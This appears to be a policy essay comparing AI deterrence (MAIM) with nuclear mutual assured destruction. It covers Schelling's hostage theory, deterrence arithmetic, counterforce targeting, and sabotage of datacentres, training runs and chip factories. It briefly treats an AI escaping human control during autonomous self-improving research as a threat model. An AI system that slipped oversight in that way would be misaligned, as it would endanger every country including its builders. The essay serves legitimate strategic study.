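# Mutual vulnerability in AI deterrence and in nuclear deterrence

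## What nuclear deterrence threatened and what AI deterrence threatens

Deterrence means trying to discourage an act by persuading whoever is considering it that it will go badly for them. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each acquired enough well-protected nuclear weapons to destroy the other's society even after absorbing a nuclear attack. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction (MAD). Neither government could protect its cities, and many strategists came to believe that this vulnerability kept both from attacking.

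AI deterrence means discouraging a state from pursuing dangerous or dominant AI by threatening to disable the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) set out the best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and compared it at length with mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. MAIM threatens datacentres, chips and partly trained models, whereas MAD threatened tens of millions of people and the industry they depended on.

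### The vocabulary of nuclear strategy

A state can deter by punishment or by denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains of the act: if you bomb our capital, we will bomb yours. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. A government that mines the only pass into its territory may deter an invader who expects to get stuck there, even without threatening revenge. Punishment depends heavily on will, because the deterring state must carry out its threat after it has already been harmed, while denial depends more on whether the obstacle works.

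Air & Space Forces Magazine, in a history of American targeting, defines counterforce strikes as those on an enemy's military forces, installations and assets, and countervalue strikes as those on its economy and population. A strike on a missile silo is counterforce, and a strike on a steel town is countervalue. The early atomic bombs were few and crude, and were useful for little except attacking cities. In the 1950s, smaller and more powerful warheads let planners choose between the two kinds of target, and the US Air Force argued for disarming an enemy rather than killing its population.

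The last pair of terms, first strike and second strike, concerns timing. Strategists normally use "first-strike capability" to mean the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces, though Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, pointed out in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) that it could mean merely the ability to attack first. An attack that destroyed every Soviet missile on its launcher would have been a first strike in the strategists' sense. A second strike is retaliation by whatever forces survive, such as a submarine that was at sea when missiles hit its home port.

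### How MAD worked

Nuclear deterrence starts with weapons that can survive an attack. In 1967, McNamara listed the American ones as 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers below ground, 41 Polaris submarines with 656 launchers, most of them under the sea at any given moment, and about 600 long-range bombers, roughly 40 percent of them on high alert. To escape retaliation, the Soviet Union would have had to destroy almost all of these, in three environments, nearly at once.

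Nuclear weapons that could survive an attack were expensive, and the Pentagon calculated their cost. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the fiscal 1968 budget, puts the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of payload at $4.5 million for Minuteman II and $14.2 million for the submarine-launched Polaris A-3. Those figures count everything in the inventory. When McNamara's staff counted only the payload that would work and would survive a heavy Soviet attack, the cost rose to $62 million for Minuteman and $31.8 million for Polaris, which made Polaris the cheaper of the two.

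Surviving weapons must then be able to reach the cities. By 1966 the US Army had a plausible anti-missile system, NIKE-X, close to production. McNamara advised President Lyndon Johnson against it in the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966). He reasoned that the Soviet Union needed a force able to destroy American society, just as the United States needed one able to destroy Soviet society. If a defence of American cities weakened the Soviet force too much, the Soviet Union would build more missiles, and the United States would be as vulnerable as before, despite the money it had spent. Two years earlier, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, he had told Johnson that if the United States tried to protect 80 percent or more of its people, the Soviet Union could frustrate the attempt for substantially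 less than the United States would spend on it.

Deterrence also depends on belief. McNamara insisted in 1967 that the capability to retaliate had to be both actual and credible. An aggressor must think that the surviving weapons exist and that their owner will use them. It then holds its fire because, however much it destroys, retaliation will end its own society. When both sides reason this way, neither has a motive to strike first. McNamara's term was "assured destruction". Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, who thought the doctrine foolish, added "mutual" to make the acronym MAD.

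### How much destruction was enough

McNamara's Defense Department estimated how much damage would be enough to deter the Soviet Union, and revised its figures several times. In his memorandum of 3 December 1964 on strategic forces, McNamara conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter. He thought it reasonable to assume that losing 25 percent of its population, or 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of its industrial capacity would destroy the Soviet Union as a national society. He called this "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation". The NIKE-X draft of 2 December 1966 set the level at roughly 20 to 30 percent of the population, counting only deaths from blast and radiation, and 50 percent of industry. By January 1968, when McNamara presented his last annual posture statement to Congress, the standard was 20 to 25 percent of the population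 and 50 percent of industry, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's documentary record. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, gives a slightly different starting point of 25 to 30 percent of the population.

The later standard probably owed as much to the diminishing effect of additional warheads as to any knowledge of what frightened the Soviet leadership. McNamara's analysts estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads, delivered after a Soviet attack, would kill about 37 million people, 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of Soviet industry. Two hundred would raise those shares to 21 and 72 percent. Beyond that, each further warhead added much less destruction, and the standard was set close to this point. The 1967 speech gave a larger figure, that 400 American warheads could destroy over a third of the Soviet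 population and half its industry, but this was an estimate of American capability and never the standard.

These percentages were a guide to how large a force to build, not a war plan. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) describes assured destruction as a concept for sizing strategic forces, a way of telling the armed services when they had enough. The plan in force from late 1962 aimed only 18 percent of American weapons at cities and industry, and most of the rest at Soviet forces. But MAD is a condition of vulnerability, and that condition existed whichever targets had priority. The American weapons that survived a Soviet attack could have destroyed Soviet cities if a president had ordered it, and Soviet leaders knew this. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which plainly favors the Air Force's side of the old dispute, therefore goes too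 far when it concludes from the targeting plan that assured destruction never took effect.

### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if one state is close to building it and its rivals are not, the rivals' survival is in danger whether or not that state keeps control of what it builds.

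If the builder keeps control of its AI, it commands a workforce of superhuman scientists and engineers and can develop new weapons faster than anyone can counter them. Some of these weapons, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's critical infrastructure in one attack, might give it the advantage in every conflict short of nuclear war. Others would upset the nuclear balance. The examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* are mostly threats to the second strike: a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, AI that locates every mobile launcher, and a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. A state without these inventions would remain vulnerable to nuclear attack but could no longer threaten its rival's cities. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result a strategic monopoly.

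An AI that escapes human control threatens every country, including the builder and its allies, whatever the builder intended.

No promise from the builder removes either fear. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original proposal, observe that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. So rivals will act to disable the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call any such act, from quiet sabotage to missile strikes, a maiming attack. They think it would be fairly easy, because frontier AI depends on enormous, conspicuous buildings, a fragile chip supply chain and companies with lax security. A government that expects such an attack has to assume that its bid for dominance will fail, so it holds back.

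Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in this position, with or without a treaty, much as nuclear rivals were in MAD before they had fully accepted it. They also want governments to maintain the arrangement by placing datacentres far from cities, opening them to inspection, and agreeing not to fortify them, a restraint they liken to the 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile defences. They hope for a stalemate that postpones superintelligence for some years while states work out how to verify one another's projects, but they do not expect it to last for decades.

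Critics have most strongly challenged the claim that a state expecting sabotage will hold back. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or suffers a maiming attack. If trying and being attacked is no worse than abstaining, a determined government may as well try. In the older vocabulary of deterrence, MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, and it lacks the disproportionate penalty that made a nuclear attack suicidal.

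Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state has more to lose by trying than it seems. A state that races under threat must spend heavily on protecting its project, which slows the research, and if it keeps ignoring warnings, it gives its rivals reason to take harsher measures. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would persist to the end against such resistance. The reply is strong, but it makes deterrence depend partly on those harsher measures, whatever they turn out to be, rather than only on the threat to the AI project.

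### The escalation ladder and its trigger

Those measures depend on how far a state is willing to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an escalation ladder for AI, which is a scale of increasingly hostile acts. It starts with espionage, in which a state only learns what its rival is doing. Next is covert sabotage, which causes setbacks that may look like ordinary technical failures. They cite as a precedent Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Above that are overt cyberattacks that disrupt a datacentre or its power supply, and then physical attacks on the same sites, though they think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. At the top are broader hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

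They want governments to discuss these steps openly, so that neither side mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the lower steps can also serve as signals. If talks have failed to establish what a state will not tolerate, that state can use a small act of interference to show a rival that it has crossed a line.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AI systems designs its own successors. It illustrates the idea with an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Ten thousand copies would, in theory, supply the labour of a million researchers working around the clock. The paper then assumes a far more modest tenfold acceleration overall, and notes that even this would compress a decade of AI development into a year.

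They argue for this trigger because a recursion leads to both of the dangers their argument began with. It could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. That answers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics who had doubted that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when only months separated them. A recursion is also the most likely way to lose control, because people would be supervising very little of a very fast process. Hendrycks and colleagues regard loss of control as the default outcome of a recursion at full speed. An inspector or a spy might also hope to recognise a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a rival would learn nothing useful from a threat to attack when "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with no settled meaning) arrives.

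A recursion may still be hard to recognise. The definition depends on the difference between research that AI systems assist and research that they conduct alone, and a laboratory can move gradually from one to the other with no visible change to the building. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before any rival had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years, and that with good inspection states could agree on earlier thresholds with a wider margin. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line, since American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. Such ambiguity may well discourage a cautious government, but it is less help to a state that must decide, on partial intelligence, whether a rival's current research is the research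 it has threatened to stop.

### Two vulnerabilities at once

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe MAIM as a vulnerability that the superpowers share in addition to MAD, not as a replacement for it. They expect each side's cities to remain exposed to the other's nuclear weapons while its AI projects become exposed to the other's sabotage. Any confrontation over a datacentre would therefore take place between states that also threaten each other with nuclear weapons.

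The two threats also differ in timing. Under MAD, a state attacks because it has been attacked, and if deterrence works the weapons are not used. Under MAIM, a state attacks because of what its rival is about to possess. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAD a system of retaliation and MAIM one of pre-emption, and they complain that critics keep judging MAIM by the standards of MAD. The complaint is fair but incomplete, because the claim that MAIM could be stable gets much of its appeal from the nuclear case. How far the nuclear case supports that claim depends on three questions.

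Comparing nuclear deterrence with AI deterrence raises three questions. The first is whether threatening a datacentre makes a government as cautious as threatening a city did. The second is who can strike back. MAD depended on the second strike, and critics doubt that a state whose AI project has been destroyed has any equivalent, while Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that it doesn't need one. The third is what happens when the sides are unequal. McNamara could assume that Moscow and Washington needed essentially the same thing from their arsenals, but AI rivals may differ widely in what they have built, how exposed it is and how well they can attack.

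## What makes something a hostage

A hostage is something one state values and a rival could destroy, but which the rival spares as long as the first state behaves as demanded. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1960) used the idea to explain why exposed cities could keep the peace. Rulers who distrusted each other had once exchanged hostages to secure their agreements. Schelling argued that nuclear missiles let each superpower hold the other's whole population hostage without taking anyone from home. He thought hostages may be the only way enemies can strike a bargain when no court can enforce a promise.

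Schelling took the hostage comparison literally. In one of his examples, every American five-year-old attends kindergarten in Russia, in schools built for the purpose, and each new class arrives before the last one leaves. He saw no chance that the United States would then start a nuclear war against Russia, though he was less sure that the Russians would believe this. Leaving the children undefended at home puts them just as much at Russia's mercy, with much less disruption. Schelling therefore suggested that a disarmament agreement might do more good by limiting defences than by limiting weapons.

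### The power to hurt

In "The Diplomacy of Violence," the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished brute force from the power to hurt. People use brute force to take something or remove an obstacle, and it succeeds when used. The power to hurt gets someone else to do something, and it works best when held in reserve. Prison can serve either purpose. A government that wants to keep criminals off the streets measures success by how many it has locked up, while one that wants to deter crime succeeds when it has few people to lock up.

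Schelling uses Genghis Khan to illustrate hostage-taking. Early in his career, Genghis Khan reportedly killed the peoples he defeated because he thought they would always be a danger to him. Later he made captives, including women, children and elderly fathers, march ahead of his army, so that anyone who resisted would endanger them first. Schelling wrote that hostages represent the power to hurt "in its purest form".

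He also retold a story from Herodotus. Hippias, the tyrant of Athens, was under siege in the Acropolis with plenty of food and drink, and the besiegers would probably have given up. Then they caught the besieged families' children, who were being sent abroad for safety. To get the children back, Hippias and his supporters agreed to leave Attica within five days. The children had no military value, and killing them would have ended the besiegers' leverage over the garrison.

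### Four tests

Schelling's account implies four tests for a hostage, and the Athenian children pass all of them. He never listed the tests himself, and he admitted that hostages were "a little difficult" to define precisely.

The owner must value the hostage apart from the forbidden act. Schelling argued that coercion can work when the victim would lose less by giving way than by suffering the threatened harm. Hippias's supporters could give up the Acropolis and keep their children. If the besiegers had merely threatened to take the Acropolis unless the garrison handed it over, the garrison would have had much less reason to agree. The holder also has to judge what the owner values, which isn't always easy. Schelling observed that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he doesn't dislike her.

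The holder must spare the hostage if the owner complies. A victim who will be killed either way has no reason to comply, so every threat needs a matching promise. Schelling showed this with a numerical game. If the threatened party escapes harm, it gets 5 points for defying the demand and 4 for complying. If it is harmed, it gets 1 point for defying and 0 for complying. The threatener gets 5 points for harming a party that has complied and only 4 for sparing it. A bare threat to punish defiance fails because the threatened party can expect harm even if it complies, so it does better to defy and take 1 point. If the threatener can also bind itself to spare a party that complies, the threatened party complies and each side gets 4.

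The holder must still be able to harm the hostage after a violation. Schelling's comparison with hostages therefore held only while neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to strike back in a surprise attack. He thought the US Navy had to look for better ways of detecting submarines, but hoped nobody would find one.

Finally, the holder must gain nothing by harming the hostage unprovoked. Schelling saw room for coercion when the other side's pain gives us little satisfaction compared with what they can do for us. If a state would benefit from destroying something regardless of how its owner behaved, it has little reason to wait for bad behaviour. The numerical game had this problem, because the threatener earned an extra point by breaking its word.

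### Cities, datacentres and training runs

Under MAIM, the forbidden act is an intelligence recursion or, more broadly, a bid for dominance through superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal could put several kinds of target at risk, and these meet the four tests to very different degrees.

| | City | Military datacentre | Commercial datacentre | Unfinished training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
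| Does the owner value it apart from the forbidden act? | Yes | Yes, for other military work | Yes, for its customers and income | Very little |
| Would the rival spare it on compliance? | Yes | Doubtful in a crisis | Probably, if the rival can verify its use | No, because complying means ending the run |
| Can the rival still harm it after a violation? | Yes, while the rival's forces survive | Perhaps | Perhaps | Only until the run finishes |
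| Does the rival gain nothing by harming it unprovoked? | Almost nothing | No, it weakens an enemy | No, though it may gain little | No, it removes a competitor |

Cities make the best hostages, with two qualifications. They contain factories and ports, so destroying one has some military value. Schelling judged that the United States gained a little militarily from bombing two industrial cities in Japan, while the Japanese lost a great deal. A city also stops being a hostage if its country acquires a working missile defence, which is one of the inventions Hendrycks and colleagues expect from superintelligence.

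A military datacentre might analyse satellite images or plan the movement of supplies. Its owner would want it even if nobody had thought of superintelligence, so it has the separate value that a hostage needs. But the rival also benefits from destroying it, especially if war seems close. A government therefore knows that it could lose the datacentre even if it keeps its AI research within agreed limits.

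Among AI facilities, a commercial datacentre is most like a city. It may serve banks, hospitals and millions of people using existing models, and it can continue to do so if the government gives up on a recursion. But the same chips could also be used for a recursion, so a rival that worries about what the datacentre could do next year has a reason to destroy it this year, even if the owner has complied. Inspection would help, because a rival that can see what the chips are doing has less to fear from leaving them alone.

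An unfinished training run makes the worst hostage. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and until it ends, its main product is a set of partly adjusted numbers. Suppose a rival demands that a developer stop a run that is part of a recursion. The developer can give up the run, or continue and risk losing it to sabotage. If it continues and succeeds, it can copy the finished model to other sites, and the rival has probably missed its chance to destroy it. A developer that stops may still be able to sell the half-trained model as an ordinary product, but this makes up for little of what it loses by abandoning superintelligence.

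The AI project fails as a hostage because building it is the act that the threat is meant to prevent. Threatening the project is closer to knocking a gun out of someone's hand than to holding his child. In Schelling's terms, this is mostly brute force. Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison of MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme fits that reading, because those efforts can succeed without frightening Iran at all, as long as they keep destroying what it builds.

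The distinction can blur because an act that only obstructs one person may hurt another. In Schelling's example, the bombing of London in 1940 caused Londoners pain and fear, but its effect on Churchill's government was that people arrived late for work. Similarly, a government might treat an AI training run ruined by sabotage as a delay, while the company that paid for it faced angry investors and decided to try something else.

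### The objection that halting costs as much as losing

This failure strengthens the objection to MAIM that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*: a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the work or a rival wrecks it. By Schelling's standard, the threat cannot coerce, because complying is no better for the state than suffering the penalty.

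The strength of the objection depends on what the rival forbids and how much it destroys. Hendrycks and colleagues don't ask states to give up AI. A government that stops short of a recursion keeps its datacentres and existing models, and can continue research in which AI systems assist human scientists. If a missile would destroy all of that, the government loses much less by halting than by being hit. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect physical attacks to be unnecessary, and covert sabotage that spoils one training run leaves the datacentre standing, so the objection is nearly at full strength for that kind of attack.

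Hendrycks and Khoja stress the cost and delay of racing under threat, and add that threats can also influence a state determined to race no matter what. If rivals reserve their harshest threats for a recursion, that state has a reason to choose less dangerous methods.

Delay is a form of obstruction and needs no hostage, because having to build thicker walls slows a racer whether or not it is afraid. But steering a racer toward a safer method depends on the racer's choice, so rivals must spare those who comply. A laboratory will switch only if it expects rivals to leave the safer method alone. Rivals would have to be able to tell the two methods apart from outside and resist the temptation to sabotage a competitor that was still making good progress.

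Two of the three RAND researchers have since developed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes discouraging conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Both proposals rely less than MAIM does on keeping AI projects easy to wreck.

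### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much depends on harm beyond the project. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let V be the value of the prize, c the cost of the project, p the chance that a rival successfully sabotages it, and H any further harm that the racer suffers if the sabotage succeeds. A state that halts before spending anything gets zero. Racing pays if

(1 − p)V − c − pH > 0.

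The racer wins the prize V with probability 1 − p, pays c for the project either way, and suffers the further harm H with probability p. Deterrence requires the racer's expected payoff to be negative, which means p must be greater than (V − c)/(V + H).

Suppose the prize V is 100 and the racer spends c = 5 pursuing it. If the racer stands to lose nothing except the project, H is zero and the rival needs a better than 95 percent chance of successful sabotage to deter it. This illustrates the objection of Rehman and colleagues, since a sabotaged racer is worse off than one that halted only by the 5 it has already spent. The required chance falls to 47.5 percent if H is 100, as large as the prize, and to about 8.6 percent if H is 1,000. Nuclear deterrence worked in this last range, where even a small chance of losing its cities outweighed anything a country could gain by attacking.

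Hendrycks and Khoja's point about cost fits into the same formula. If protecting the project raises c from 5 to 30, and H is still zero, sabotage needs to succeed only 70 percent of the time to deter the racer. But the protection may also cut the rival's chance of success from 90 percent to 60 percent, in which case the racer has spent 25 more and now has good reason to continue.

The size of the prize is a bigger problem for MAIM. A government that expects superintelligence to bring a strategic monopoly will put V far above 100. With V at 10,000, c at 5 and H at 1,000, the rival needs to succeed about 91 percent of the time. A government that also takes the risk of losing control seriously will lower its estimate of V. That estimate may even fall below zero, in which case no threat is needed to stop it. The hardest government to deter is one that expects the monopoly but dismisses the risk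 of losing control.

Halting may also have negative value for a government. If it expects its rival to build superintelligence instead, it could prefer a poor chance of winning to the certainty of coming second. The side making the threat therefore has to promise to restrain its own project as well as to spare the other side's datacentres.

### Severity and credibility

Since a large H contributes so much to deterrence, a government might want to threaten something terrible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* includes among its conditions for deterrence that the potency of the threat must exceed the potential net gains from the forbidden act, and that the deterrer's capability and will must be credible. The more severe the threat, the harder it is to believe that the deterrer is willing to carry it out.

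Schelling noted that a threat's credibility may depend on how much carrying it out would harm the threatener. If a state destroyed a rival's cities over a training run, it would probably lose its own cities in return. Schelling wrote that killing a hundred million Soviet people in reply to a nuclear attack would be useless for stopping it, because the attack would already have happened. A threat to kill that many people over a training run is even harder to believe than a threat to do so after a nuclear attack.

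Doubt of this kind quickly reduces the deterrent effect of a severe threat. If H is 1,000 but the racer sees only a 1 percent chance that its rival would inflict it after successful sabotage, the expected further harm is 10. With V = 100 and c = 5, sabotage must again succeed more than 86 percent of the time to deter the racer, which is close to the rate required with no threat of further harm.

Some threats are believable without any effort. Schelling remarked in *The Art of Commitment* that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had stayed up all night checking whether it was the right decision. People expect a country to defend itself. They are less ready to believe that it would go to war over a distant territory, because many territories are not worth a war.

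Sabotage is closer to the Churchill end of this range. It demands less of the saboteur than war would, the saboteur may be able to deny it, and it removes the thing the saboteur fears. A rival would often want to carry it out even if it had never made a threat. Because the rival gains from sabotage even without provocation, a training run is a very poor hostage, but the threat against it is believable.

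In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney writes that China would first have to expect American superintelligence to disempower it, and then have to choose sabotage. He puts the probability of the first step at only about 70 percent, partly because Chinese officials may find such futuristic speculation hard to take seriously.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford reads MAIM as depending on a racer that would rather concede some AI development than go to war. That reading supplies the missing H, but only if the racer believes that war would follow. Threats of penalties short of war might be easier to believe. MIRI describes American policy on Taiwan as a threat of possible military intervention and severe economic consequences, and governments could also threaten economic penalties for a recursion. They would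 then be threatening things other than AI, and would have to show that the penalties would end if the recursion stopped.

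## Is threatening AI projects a counterforce posture?

Because an AI project makes a poor hostage, threatening one may be more like threatening a missile silo than a city. American governments spent decades trying to plan nuclear wars that would spare cities and begin with counterforce targets such as silos, but their plans kept including the enemy's economy. MAIM's proponents, who hope to confine a conflict to AI projects, face a similar difficulty.

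### Counterforce from 1962 to 2026

Counterforce strikes are usually meant to limit damage to the side that launches them, since a missile destroyed in its silo cannot hit a city. Global Security Review quotes McNamara as saying that if American forces failed to deter a nuclear attack, their second goal was to "limit damage to our population and industrial capacity". Missile and air defences can serve the same purpose.

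In *The No-Cities Doctrine*, a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962, McNamara said that if the Soviet Union launched a major attack on NATO, the alliance's main military objective should be to destroy the enemy's forces, not its civilian population. NATO would hold back enough weapons to destroy Soviet society "if driven to it", which would give Moscow a strong reason not to attack American cities. The doctrine therefore depended on holding cities hostage too, because Soviet cities gave NATO leverage only while they were still standing. The speech caused a furor, and McNamara soon played the idea down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011).

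The war plans still included counterforce attacks on a large scale. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) describes the options available in 1971. A pre-emptive attack on Soviet and Chinese long-range nuclear forces outside cities, and on high-level command centres, would have used about 3,200 bombs and warheads against 1,700 installations. Adding conventional forces, nuclear targets inside cities and 70 percent of urban industry raised the total to about 4,200 weapons against 6,500 installations. Even after later revisions, the smallest option used 2,500 warheads, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, a 1973 government study.

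President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, doubted that anyone would believe a threat to do this over a crisis in Europe or the Middle East. In January 1974 Nixon ordered planners to prepare a wide range of limited nuclear options. Two months later his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told Congress that Washington needed choices "other than suicide or surrender" (quoted in *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006).

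Limited options were added to the large attacks, which still targeted the economy. Burr shows that in his guidance of April 1974, Schlesinger told planners that a major attack should do moderate damage to about 70 percent of the Soviet or Chinese "war-supporting economic base". Factories were also easier to destroy than missiles. A White House review of the early 1970s had concluded that American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet Union's nuclear delivery systems, and so could not do much to limit damage to the United States.

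Better technology may have changed that. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that accurate weapons and better sensors were making nuclear forces harder to protect. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center summary of the article, estimates that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance now. With one warhead aimed at each of 200 silos, the expected number destroyed rises from 18 to 180. At the 90 percent rate, aiming a second warhead at each silo would leave about two standing, if the failures were independent. Even two surviving missiles could destroy cities, so a government that wants to limit damage needs near-perfect results.

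Mobile missiles and submarines are harder to attack because the attacker has to find them first. Lieber and Press think that radar satellites, drones and faster data processing are making them easier to find. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that the article gave no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable. Their objection has little bearing on the evidence about silos, but it leaves a serious gap in any claim that counterforce now works against whole arsenals.

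The United States may now be moving away from damage limitation. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, is leading a review of nuclear strategy that would give it less emphasis, according to an NBC News story reported in the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Colby said in August 2026 that a plausible plan could not be "We take them out, you know, problem solved". He wants more limited options instead, much as Kissinger did. In the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang support dropping damage limitation, partly because it has enlarged arsenals and could tempt an enemy to launch early. They oppose adding tactical nuclear weapons because nobody can guarantee that even a small nuclear strike would stay limited.

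### Three ways to classify a maiming attack

The case for calling a maiming attack counterforce is that the attacker disables the project to limit future damage to itself from weapons that a superintelligence might invent. The attack doesn't depend on making the other side suffer, and would work just as well if the datacentre were empty and nobody was hurt.

The target's function fits the counterforce category less neatly, because a silo holds a weapon, whereas a training site produces an AI that might later design one. The nearest nuclear equivalent of a training site is a weapons laboratory or a uranium enrichment plant. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, discusses a similar category, "war-supporting industry", in *Two Myths about Counterforce* (Acton, 2023). He proposes that the United States stop targeting nuclear forces and instead target conventional forces and this industry, which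 presumably includes plants producing energy, oil, metals and munitions. He regards this as different from targeting the population, although many of the plants are in or near cities. A datacentre where an AI designs weapons would belong in the same category as a munitions plant.

The effects of partial success also differ. A nuclear strike that destroys half of an enemy's missiles reduces the damage the enemy can do, whereas sabotage that destroys half of a developer's chips may only delay the AI the developer is building.

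A maiming attack can also be seen as a strike on a weapon that does not exist yet. American war planners reserved their pre-emptive options for when intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM pre-emption, but they expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. Its owner would then still have to build weapons and decide to use them. Strategists usually call an attack that far in advance preventive. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor was one such attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* also uses the word "preventive", and gives as precedents Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme.

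Hendrycks and Khoja answer the charge that such an attack comes too early by arguing that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. This is plausible if the bid is unmistakable. But an analyst who can tell roughly what a missile can do from a photograph of its silo would have to guess what a datacentre's AI will be able to invent, who will control it and what they will want. The preventive label therefore seems right, even if some preventive attacks are justified.

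The argument for calling a maiming attack countervalue is economic. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that as AI agents take over more work, a country's power may depend on how many advanced chips it has. If so, destroying a large share of those chips would resemble destroying much of the country's workforce or industry. The economic loss would be the same even if the attacker cared only about superintelligence.

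In the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press classify a strike by its target alone and treat the attacker's purpose as a separate question. A state may strike a military base to disarm an enemy, punish it or coerce it, and the same is true of a datacentre. One test of purpose is whether the attacker would still want to strike if it knew the recursion had stopped. If it would, it wants to punish or weaken its rival.

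Attacking only military targets doesn't guarantee that civilians will be safe either. Acton cites an estimate that American strikes on China's three new silo fields, all in remote deserts, could kill millions of people even if they were ordered to shelter, and tens of millions if they were not. Most would die in Beijing, which is 700 kilometres from the nearest field but usually downwind. Lieber and Press, writing for the Atlantic Council, call the American policy of aiming only at military sites a "costly fiction", because a massive retaliatory strike would still hit cities. An attack on a datacentre with malware or conventional missiles would produce no fallout and would probably kill far fewer people. Most of the harm to civilians would come from losing the services the datacentre provided.

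### Four hard cases

A sealed government training site is the easiest target to call counterforce. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss an American example, a desert compound staffed by top researchers and openly dedicated to a strategic monopoly. It would serve no ordinary customers, and a rival could stop worrying about it once the project ended. An attack would still be preventive, because the compound would hold no finished weapon. The people inside would also be scientists and technicians, and in this scenario many would be Chinese nationals. China might therefore have to choose between killing its own citizens and using quieter methods.

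A commercial cloud region is a cluster of datacentres that a company rents out to many customers. Suppose one customer is a laboratory running a recursion, and the others include a hospital network and a payroll firm. Whether an attack on the region is counterforce or countervalue depends on the weapon as well as the target. If saboteurs corrupt only the laboratory's training data, they remove a dangerous capability without harming the other customers, which is close to counterforce. A missile, or malware that disables the cooling system, would hit every customer and do serious countervalue damage, even if the attacker wanted only to stop the laboratory.

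Chip factories are further from the feared weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists tampering with them as a method of covert sabotage, but a chip made today could end up being used for a recursion, a weather forecast or a company's customer service. An attacker would therefore be preventing many possible projects, most of them harmless. The world also relies on Taiwan for high-end AI chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that a Chinese invasion would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI. Beijing could therefore gain from disabling a Taiwanese factory even if nobody was attempting a recursion. An attack for that reason would be economic warfare, and it would first harm Taiwan, a third party.

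Whether a power plant is a counterforce target depends mainly on what else it supplies. A plant that serves only one datacentre is effectively part of that datacentre. If the plant also feeds a city, an attack may shut down water pumps and hospitals but would do little lasting damage to the AI project, because the developer keeps its chips and saved models and can resume when the electricity returns. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless include power plants among the targets on their ladder, so a government that wanted to claim a counterforce posture would have to spare any plant that served much besides AI.

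### Can the threat stay confined to AI?

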